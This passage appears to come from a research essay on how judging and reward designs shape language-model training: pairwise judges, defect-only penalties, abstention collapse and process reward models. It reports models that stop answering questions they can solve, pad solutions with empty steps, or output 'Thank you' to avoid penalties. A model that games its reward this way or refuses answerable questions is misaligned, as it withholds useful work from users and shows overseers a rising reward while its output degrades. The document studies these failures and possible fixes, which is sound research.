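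They tested this on 200 texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the pairs closest in difficulty and 96% of those furthest apart. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the teachers' ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of all pairs, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68.

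This is encouraging for detecting opportunity cost, because large losses come from choosing the worse of two outputs that are far apart in value. But teachers and models can see how hard a text is by reading it, whereas a judge may not be able to tell from reading plans A and B what either would achieve. The plans might then look close, and the judge might consistently choose the worse one.

Some verdicts also form cycles, in which P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. No set of scores can represent a cycle. If the three verdicts are the same every time, the best fit gives all three essays the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent for 4% of prompts when the models clearly differed and 8.5% when they were similar.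 For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%.

Because of these inconsistencies, a leaderboard that compares every model with a single rival can change when the rival changes. Xu and colleagues instead compared 20 models with one another and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles in any of their tests, perhaps because they counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were reordered. But when three or more answers appear together, one can change how the others are ranked. Tripathi and colleagues found that replacing a third answer reversed the preference between the first two in 7% to 17% of cases. Adding rivals to help a judge notice Plan B could therefore also change how the judge ranks the other answers.

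### Judging what a model could not have written

Comparison is most useful if a judge can recognize a better output that it couldn't have produced. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how well they answered prompts and by how well they judged answers, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard for both. Models that answered better were usually better judges, with a correlation between the two rankings of 0.84 on one set of prompts and 0.97 on a harder, more technical set.

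These correlations exclude pairs for which GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers, which made up more than half of each set. With all pairs included, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. GPT-4o also ranked an earlier version of itself first, a sign that models favor models from their own family.

A strong correlation doesn't show whether any particular model judges better than it writes. The rankings might be the same whether all 15 models could recognize answers well beyond their own ability or none of them could. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can sometimes write better than they evaluate, but find checking easier than writing on other tasks. The correlation does suggest that a model too weak to think of Plan B is also likely to be one of the weaker judges of it.

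### A valuable but dangerous plan

Ranking could also reward a plan that is valuable but dangerous. Suppose Plan C would produce results worth 60 but involves work on a dangerous virus without proper containment. A judge who considers only the results would prefer Plan C to Plan B.

Even if harm counts as part of a plan's value, a judge will rank Plan C low only if the judge notices the danger and gives it enough weight. The judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment knew the requirements, yet often preferred a confident answer that broke one of them. Checking for serious problems separately seems safer, especially since critics are already good at finding them.

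The laboratory can combine the two methods by rejecting every plan with a severe defect and then ranking the remaining plans by value. Counting defects alone selects Plan A, and ranking by results alone selects Plan C. The combined rule rejects Plan C and selects Plan B, whose author can then fix its two minor defects.

The rule works only if "severe" is defined sensibly. If the check rejects plans for any defect at all, it rejects Plan B, and the laboratory returns to Plan A and loses 30. Even with a sensible definition, critics sometimes invent problems. If the check wrongly rejects Plan B one time in ten, the average loss is 3. Letting authors repair their plans or challenge a complaint would recover some of this loss but take more time.

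A strict rule can also exclude a plan that was worth the risk. If Plan C were still worth 60 with the possible harm fully counted, rejecting it would leave the laboratory 20 worse off. The laboratory might reasonably accept that loss if it doesn't trust anyone's estimate of the harm.

Dangerous plans that pass the check are a bigger problem, because ranking can single them out. Suppose 5% of plans have a severe defect that also makes them look unusually valuable, and the check misses one in ten of these. A plan picked at random then has only a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and passing. But among 100 independently written plans, the chance that at least one does so is

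$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

and the ranking would probably put that plan first. Collecting more rivals makes it more likely that the laboratory finds Plan B, but it also gives dangerous plans more chances to get through. The laboratory can reduce the risk by checking the winning plan again, more thoroughly and preferably with a different critic, before anyone carries it out.

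## What a model learns when only defects are penalized

A laboratory could also skip the ranking and train its model directly on the critic's findings. The simplest way to turn those findings into a reward is to subtract something for every defect:

$$r(y) = -\sum_k w_k\, d_k(y)$$

Here $d_k(y)$ is the number of defects of type $k$ in output $y$, and $w_k$ is the penalty for each one. The highest possible reward is zero, and every output without defects receives it. A model can therefore raise its reward by making fewer mistakes or by writing less that could be wrong.

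### Fewer claims, fewer defects

Suppose each claim in a report has a 5% chance of being false, and the critic catches every false claim and subtracts 1. A true claim is worth 1 to the user, while a false one costs the user 4. On average, a claim is worth

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 4 = 0.75$$

to the user, but it lowers the reward by 0.05.

| Claims in the report | Average value to the user | Average reward |
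|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| 20 | 15 | −1 |

The empty report gets the highest reward, even though it is worth the least to the user. Making the model more accurate doesn't reverse this order. If only one claim in a thousand were false, a report with 20 claims would have an expected reward of −0.02, which is still below the empty report's 0. The user would want every claim that is more than 80% likely to be true, because $q - 4(1-q)$ is positive when $q$ is above 0.8, but the reward discourages any claim that isn't certain.

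The laboratory could require a minimum number of claims, but the best-scoring report would then contain only that many. If the task demands five claims and the critic subtracts 1 for each missing one, each of the first five raises the average reward by 0.95, and every claim after that lowers it by 0.05. The best-scoring report therefore has five claims and is worth 3.75 instead of 15. Training would also favor the five safest claims, which may be true but not useful. The laboratory could raise the minimum, but it would need to know how much a good report on each topic should contain.

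Penalties alone can work well when the requirement covers nearly everything people want. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training two models on mathematics problems by making their wrong answers less likely, without directly reinforcing the right ones. The models improved whether they had one attempt at a problem or 256, and they often matched or beat models trained with standard algorithms that also learn from right answers. Reinforcing only right answers improved the first attempt but hurt results over many attempts, because the answers became less varied.

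This is the closest real test of a defect-only reward, and it shows that such rewards don't always teach a model to say nothing. But a mathematics problem calls for an answer, so a model normally can't avoid the penalty by not giving one. All correct answers are also equally good, which isn't true of research plans without defects.

### Ties among flawless outputs

Suppose 90% of a model's plans have defects, 9% are defect-free and worth 10, and 1% are defect-free and worth 40. If training eliminates the defective plans and changes nothing else, 90% of the remaining plans will be worth 10 and 10% will be worth 40. The better plans become ten times as common, but penalizing defects won't increase their share further, because none of the remaining plans have any.

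The proportions stay the same because of how reward and the KL penalty combine. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the starting probabilities of two outputs with the same reward by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The experiment with wrong answers is consistent with this, since penalizing an answer moved its probability to other plausible answers, in line with the probabilities the model already gave them.

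Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, runs into ties in a more direct way. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives each an advantage, which measures how far its reward is from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four plans receive rewards of 0, 0, −1 and −3, their average is −1 and their advantages are about 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training reinforces the two flawless plans equally, even if one is worth four times as much as the other. If all four are flawless, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward then has no effect on the update, so the update depends only on the KL penalty, if there is one.

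Ties become more common as defects become rarer. If a share $p$ of outputs is flawless and the rest all earn the same lower reward, a group of $g$ outputs ties with probability

$$p^g + (1-p)^g$$

In groups of eight, every output is flawless, and so ties, 43% of the time when 90% of outputs are flawless and 85% of the time when 98% are. Groups also tie when every output fails. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training, so the model effectively stopped learning.

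*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this has the advantage of automatically concentrating training on problems at the edge of the model's ability. That is sensible if the only goal is output without defects. If value also matters, training on a task ends just when the outputs differ only in value.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists some of the ways researchers deal with ties. DAPO discards tied groups and samples again, while GRESO tries to predict which prompts will tie and skips them. RL-ZVP creates advantages from how uncertain the model was about each word or word piece. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes adding made-up failures to a group of correct answers, which gives every correct answer the same positive advantage. These methods can save computing time or keep the model learning, but none identifies which flawless output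 is worth more.

### Filtering versus ranking

Developers can also use a defect check to choose among finished outputs, without any training. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the check passes exactly the top half. The developer samples $n$ outputs and picks one at random from those that pass, or from all of them if none do. The average quality of the choice is

$$0.75 - \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}$$

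A judge who could rank the outputs perfectly would instead get $n/(n+1)$ on average.

| Outputs sampled | Pass-fail check | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Beyond a handful of samples, drawing more keeps improving the output selected by ranking but not the one selected by the check. A stricter check would help, since with 16 samples the best cutoff passes about the top 17% and gives an average quality of 0.89. But finding that cutoff requires knowing how quality is distributed, and a check that strict measures value more than defects.

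The example makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because real judges don't rank perfectly and real defect checks don't pass exactly the better half. If defects were unrelated to quality, the outputs that passed the check would still average 0.50.

### When a model should decline to answer

Abstention, or declining to answer, is the best-measured case of a model saying less to avoid defects. Researchers can force the model to answer and see whether it knew. A common rule gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts $L$ for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the model has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

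$$q - L(1-q) = (1+L)q - L$$

This is positive when $q$ is above $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when $q$ is above 50%. The threshold rises to 80% with a penalty of 4 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

A defect-only reward is harsher than this rule, which still rewards right answers. If a right answer earned $a$ points instead of 1, the threshold would be $L/(a+L)$. With $a = 0$, the threshold is 100% however small the penalty, so always abstaining is the best policy. In the experiments below, by contrast, abstaining on everything does not maximize the reward.

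Telling models about the penalty without training them on it has very little effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated penalties of up to 100 in the prompt, and leading models of the time still almost never abstained, even though their reported confidence was informative. On the hardest test, at high penalties, abstaining whenever GPT-5-nano's reported confidence fell below the threshold would have nearly eliminated its average loss. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, similarly found that 11 models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. Training models on the rule has a much stronger effect, and can make them abstain too often.

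### Silence on questions the model could answer

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions under this rule. The model began each response by choosing whether to answer or refuse, so the researchers could measure its exact probability of answering. They mixed questions it usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points on average.

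They then tracked 500 easier questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. It had kept the ability to answer correctly, and doing so would have earned points on most of these questions.

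A control run showed that penalties on hard questions had taught the model to stay silent on easy ones. The researchers removed the harder questions' contribution to the reward update and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random numbers. The median chance of answering then stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions.

One of their simulations illustrates the incentives. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and the penalty is 4.5.

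| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.475 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy half | 0.225 |

Answering only the easy half is best, but the model has to learn to tell the halves apart. It can stop losing points more quickly by becoming less likely to answer any question. As it answers less, the average reward rises toward zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

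Che and colleagues identify three conditions for this kind of collapse. First, answering everything has to lose points on average. Second, the model has to decide through a shared mechanism with a limited range, so that training it not to answer one question also makes it less likely to answer others. Third, the model has to choose during training whether to abstain. In the class of models they analyze, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

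### Why the KL penalty doesn't bring the answers back

The KL penalty is supposed to keep a model close to where it started, and this model started out answering nearly everything. But the penalty fades along with the answers. Let $p$ be the chance of answering a question, $v$ the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and $v_0$ its starting value. The push on $v$ is

$$p(1-p)\Big[(1+L)q - L - \beta(v - v_0)\Big]$$

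The first part inside the brackets is the average reward for answering, and the last part is the pull of the KL penalty back toward $v_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's push on the model measured zero and the KL penalty's push was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$. In the control run at the same step, the reward's push measured 108.

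GRPO adds a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out the size of the penalty the developers chose. Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and one gives a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9 and seven zeros, and the wrong answer's advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, the same as with a penalty of 1. A lone right answer gets +2.65. Once answers are this rare, training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developers wanted 90%. In their full-model runs, Che and colleagues used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so this problem can't have caused the collapse there.

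Discarding tied groups and sampling again doesn't help either. Their analysis shows that the average push per sampled output stays exactly the same.

### Collapses in other experiments

The same thing has happened unintentionally. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on factual questions with a penalty of 1. With the smallest batches they tried, one model soon abstained on every question. All its samples then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning. Early in training, many groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, so abstaining always scored above average in those groups.

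Even without a total collapse, the model lost many correct answers. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B abstained 83.0% of the time after this training and answered only 11.9% correctly. It had answered 23.0% correctly before, and training that instead rewarded only right answers raised this to 37.0%. The result fits the first condition for collapse, since the model gave more wrong answers than right ones before training.

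A model can also settle on safe options other than abstention. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. The reward was 1 for winning, 0.5 for surviving without finishing, and 0 for hitting a mine. With a standard training algorithm, the model never won a game, but it also never hit a mine, so a reviewer who counted only errors would have given it a perfect record.

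### Runs that recovered or never collapsed

Other models have learned to abstain selectively under much the same rule. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that with a penalty of 1, abstention rose on one group of questions and fell on another. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough for a model to score well by answering everything. With a penalty of 1, GRPO's division also doesn't distort the threshold, because the threshold is already 50%.

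Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several penalties on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and the overall error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but that rate fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. On mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, and the model still got 87.6% of the problems right. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on about a third of the problems.

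A model that abstains can be asked again. Mohamadi and colleagues did this whenever the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, which raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. A user who gets an honest "I don't know" also at least knows to look elsewhere, unlike one who gets a wrong answer.

Why do some models recover and others not? Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, describe a competition between two trends. A model that keeps answering gets better at it, which makes answering more worthwhile. Meanwhile, the penalties make answers rarer, which leaves less to learn from. If $p$ is now the model's accuracy when it answers, answering pays on average when the penalty is below

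$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model started with an accuracy of 70.1% on grade-school mathematics, which puts the initial limit on the penalty at about 2.3. Two runs with a penalty of about 9 collapsed. One run with a penalty of about 2.9 did not collapse, although that was above the initial limit. A model needs an accuracy of about 74% to gain from answering at that penalty, so a fairly small improvement would be enough.

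A single surviving run is weak evidence, but a logic task provided a more careful test. The model could safely claim, without proof, that a statement followed from given facts, and receive a fixed reward. Or it could try to show that the statement didn't follow, and receive a larger reward if a checker accepted the argument. In the control runs, a lottery replaced the checker and gave the larger reward at the model's starting success rate, so getting better brought no extra reward. Below the limit, five of nine runs with the checker survived, and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

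This suggests starting with a lenient reward and tightening it once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, models trained this way chose the checkable option on at least 67% of the statements that didn't follow. Models trained under the strict reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. For abstention, the equivalent would be starting with a small penalty and raising it later, though Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test that.

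Recovery can also be very slow. Che and colleagues repeated their experiment once with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer, collapsed by step 10, and then answered almost nothing for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median chance of answering returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions. A developer who ended training at step 5,000 would have concluded that the collapse was permanent.

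### Keeping the model answering

Che and colleagues' own repair is to take away the choice. During training, the model always answers and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its score is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developers decide only after training how confident the model must be for users to see its answer.

The first term is necessary because it rewards right answers. Without it, a model with a 40% chance of being right would score 0.76 on average by reporting 40% confidence, but it could score the maximum of 1 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence. A reward for accurate confidence alone is another defect-only reward, since it penalizes only misjudged confidence. According to the analysis, $\alpha$ should be greater than 1.

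With $\alpha$ set to 2, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. In a single run, the larger model reached 94% accuracy and was confident enough to answer 98% of questions. These results come from short trivia questions and one family of models, and the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state. They haven't shown that the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

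This method also lets developers change the threshold without retraining. Another way to get that flexibility is to state the required accuracy in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model for several penalties, but it responded only weakly to the penalty it was given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the first single model that learned to follow such targets.

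Arora and colleagues kept the safe option but changed what training maximizes. If $P_S$ is the chance of success, $P_E$ the chance of an error, and $c$ the reward for the safe option, their method maximizes

$$(1-c)\ln P_S + c\,\ln(1-P_E)$$

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training keeps discouraging a policy that always plays safe. In Minesweeper, the model won 77.4% of its games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

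Gao and colleagues instead made the reward for abstaining depend on the other samples. If any answer in the group is right, abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer. If none is, abstaining earns full marks. Their training also begins with a stage in which half of the questions reward only right answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show what each reward gives up:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
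|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Penalty of 1, abstaining earns 0 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the paper's method scores 26.0 points per hundred questions, compared with 23.4 for the ordinary penalty and 12.6 for rewarding only right answers. Although its score is the highest of the three, the method produces far fewer right answers than training without any reward for abstaining.

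### Charging for a missed answer

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, put opportunity cost into the calculation explicitly. Suppose a share $\hat{p}$ of the model's attempts at a question is right, leaving out abstentions. With a penalty of 1, abstaining avoids an average loss of $1-\hat{p}$ but gives up an average gain of $\hat{p}$. The difference is

$$(1-\hat{p}) - \hat{p} = 1 - 2\hat{p}$$

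If three of eight samples are right, one is wrong and four are abstentions, $\hat{p}$ is 0.75 and each abstention gets a correction of −0.5. If every attempt is wrong, the correction is +1.

Pan and colleagues add this number to the advantage after GRPO has compared the samples. Adding it to the reward beforehand would change the group's average and standard deviation and weaken the signal for right answers on hard questions. When they tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points compared with the ordinary rule.

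The correction's gains were small. It improved the model's score for choosing when to abstain, which counts both unnecessary and missed abstentions, on 17 of 31 sets of questions. Average accuracy was 72.6% with the correction and 72.7% without it. Each result comes from a single training run. With the correction at 30% strength, abstention scores and accuracy both got worse. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, but it could also mean that results vary a lot from run to run.

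The correction needs at least one attempted answer in the group. If all eight samples abstain, $\hat{p}$ can't be estimated, so the correction can't help a model that already abstains every time. It also treats all right answers as equally good. It could discourage a model from declining to write a research plan, but it would not favor Plan B over Plan A.

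## Correct steps without progress and true statements without use

An output can also contain parts that have no errors but contribute nothing. A solution to a mathematics problem may restate the question several times, and a biography may include true facts about something else. A critic who looks only for errors would not object to either. These parts are easier to study than Plan A's shortfall because evaluators can always compare the output with a version that omits them. Several experiments have measured what models do when training rewards correct steps or true statements.

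### How a process reward model scores a step

An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, usually by predicting whether the final answer is right. A process reward model scores each step, which gives training more information about where a solution went wrong. It has to learn from labeled steps, which are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used dataset, PRM800K, required 800,000 human labels and covers only 12,000 problems.

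Labelers must decide how to label a step like "We need to find the number of possible committees", which is correct but gets the solver no closer to the answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early model by Lightman and colleagues learned to score correct steps above both incorrect and irrelevant ones.

Automatic labeling can fail to distinguish correct steps from steps that make progress. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model finish the solution eight times from each step, and labeled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the step is labeled correct 83% of the time. Restating the question leaves the chance about the same, so a restatement is usually labeled correct on any problem the model can sometimes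 solve.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues argued that a step should earn a reward for the progress it makes, whether or not it is correct in itself. Let $P_h$ be the chance that a model continuing from step $h$ will reach the right answer, and $P_0$ the chance before the first step. The advantage of step $h$ is

$$A_h = P_h - P_{h-1}$$

In GRPO, the advantage was the distance from the group's average reward. Here it is the change in the chance of success.

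One of the problems in their paper asks how many ways a club with 25 members can choose a 4-person committee. With invented chances, a three-step solution might look like this:

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | | 40% | |
| 1. "We need to count the possible committees." | Yes | 40% | 0 |
| 2. "Order doesn't matter, so the number is (25 × 24 × 23 × 22) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1)." | Yes | 90% | 0.5 |
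| 3. "That equals 12,650." | Yes | 100% | 0.1 |

If every correct step earned 1 point, the solution would earn 3, and ten more restatements would raise that to 13. The advantages add up to 0.6 however many restatements the model adds, because the chances in the middle cancel out:

$$(P_1 - P_0) + (P_2 - P_1) + (P_3 - P_2) = P_3 - P_0$$

Rewarding the chance of success itself, instead of the change in it, would bring the problem back, because each restatement would earn 0.4. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model with this kind of reward, it learned to begin its answers with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". On the committee question, it then wrote the right formula but miscalculated the result.

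The advantage compares a step with the average step the model might have taken from the same point, while regret compares it with the best one. A step that raises the chance of success from 40% to 45% has an advantage of 0.05, even if another step would have raised it to 90%. Success here means only a right final answer, so to use the method on research plans, a laboratory would have to replace the chance of a right answer with an estimate of the finished plan's value.

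### Whose chance of success to measure

The model in training is the obvious one to use, but adding its own advantages gives the same update as rewarding only the final answer, because standard reinforcement learning already works them out from the final rewards.

Setlur and colleagues measure the chance of success with a separate policy, called the prover. A very weak prover fails from every step and a very strong one succeeds from every step, so the success rates of either don't distinguish useful steps from useless ones. One way to adjust a prover's strength is to let a model try several times and count a success if any attempt is right.

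Suppose a useful step raises the chance for a single attempt from 20% to 40%:

| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 59% | 87% | 0.28 |
| 32 | over 99.9% | almost 100% | under 0.001 |

In the search experiments with a small model, four attempts worked better than two or 32. The best prover can also be weaker than the model it helps. A 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover. The prover's ratings of steps must still roughly match those of the model in training, or the two rewards will conflict.

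The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They trained a verifier to predict the prover's advantages and combined its scores with a score for the final answer. Using the verifier to choose among partial solutions was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking the one an outcome reward model scored highest. In reinforcement learning, adding the advantages improved accuracy by over 6% compared with rewarding final answers alone, and training needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier automatic process rewards had produced gains of just 1% to 2%.

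Setlur and colleagues credit most of these gains to better exploration, since a good step now earns a reward even if the solution later fails. The results therefore strongly support rewarding progress, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from giving no reward to useless steps.

### What models do when correct steps earn rewards

The effect of a useless step depends on how training combines the step scores. Suppose a solution has three correct steps, which score 1 each, and one wrong step, which scores 0, and the model then adds four correct restatements.

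| Way of combining scores | Original solution | With four restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues added up the step scores and combined the total with a reward for the right answer. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 24.9% of the test problems before training and 30.6% after training with only the reward for right answers. Training with the combined reward lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

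The model had learned to write many short, empty steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced steps like "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Establish formula", which scored 0.96, without finding any pattern or formula. Later steps were just single words or emoji. The reward model gave these low scores, such as 0.13, but the answer's reward was the sum of its step scores, so each positive score raised the total, which reached 146.42.

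The researchers tried two repairs. The first subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so poor steps lose points and good steps earn nothing. This makes the step scores a defect-only reward, but the separate reward for right answers still trains the model to solve the problem. The second repair credits each step with its own score but not the scores of later steps. With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a percentage point above training with the right-answer reward alone. The repairs prevented the damage, but the step scores then added little for this model.

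In one of Rahman and colleagues' reward designs, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that a process reward model marked correct, and 60% was its rating of the whole solution. The number of steps grew steadily during training. In their example, a problem about numbers written in different bases, the model being trained used 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 after 270. The longer solution had separate steps for remarks such as "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used."

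Both solutions reached the right answer, 70, but the longer one wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the reward model detected this error, the solution would lose 1/39 of its step score, about half of what a 19-step solution would lose. Averaging the step scores therefore rewards padding when a solution contains mistakes, but not when every step is already correct. Of the four reward designs that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one produced the least accurate model.

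Another design had the opposite problem. It divided each step's reward by the number of steps and compared steps across different solutions. The step in a single-step solution could earn 1, while each step in a ten-step solution could earn at most 0.1. Models soon put their entire solution into one step.

The reward model could also give full marks to work on the wrong problem. Before Rahman and colleagues restricted the format of answers, one model failed a question about walking speed, then added the solution to an unrelated matrix exercise and received the maximum reward.

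### Separating the sum from the step scores

Models may pad because training adds up the step scores, or because the scores reward correctness. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same step scores in two ways. One version used the usual sum. The other valued each step by the lowest score from that step onward, and gave no credit or blame to steps after the worst one. They also tried both versions with an extra reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems.

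| | Step scores only | Step scores and some known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Collapsed at step 25 of training | Collapsed at step 25 of training |
| Minimum | Stable for over 200 steps, then collapsed at step 270 | Stable |

When training used the sum of the step scores, the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. In a nine-step example, the first three steps only planned the work and scored between 0.75 and 0.99, while several later steps had negative scores. Adding up the scores gave the planning steps high totals, so training made planning more likely and solving less likely. By step 80 of training, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. When training used the minimum instead, a single bad step lowered the value of every step before it, and accuracy rose to 49.3%.

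So the sum caused the early collapse, at least for this model and these scores. The late collapse had a different cause, because the model no longer gained anything by adding steps. It began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Such answers contain no wrong step, and the reward model scored each step without information about whether more would follow. The late collapse happened in every run that relied on step scores alone, and resembles the empty report that earned the highest defect-only reward. Known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on right answers.

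Checking answers doesn't prevent all padding. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, the model started writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still marked correct. Training collapsed within five steps after these solutions first appeared.

### True facts that don't answer the question

Rewarding true statements has a similar weakness. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write accurate long answers. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. If it found support for $F$ of the $T$ claims, the answer earned

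$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

This is nearly the answer's precision, the share of its claims that are true. Like a penalty for false claims, a reward for precision alone should favor short answers, because one true claim scores as well as fifty. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also raises the score for making more true claims. One true claim scores 0.5, nine score 0.9 and fifty score 0.98. The model therefore has a strong reason to make several claims, but little reason to go from thirty to forty.

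The researchers also tried adding a reward for detail, based on the number of supported claims, and one for relevance. For relevance, an answer earned a bonus if a model judged it better than the original model's answer. In the final evaluation, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Comparisons won |
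|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points. The answers also became more detailed, with 30.0 supported claims instead of 23.5. This contradicts both the simple prediction and the paper's introduction, which describes answers getting shorter and less detailed. The total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but the model replaced unsupported claims with supported ones instead of just leaving them out.

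The simple prediction was more accurate at an earlier stage of the project. Before any reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision, calculated without the extra 1. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The two stages differ in other ways, so the extra 1 may not explain the whole difference in results.

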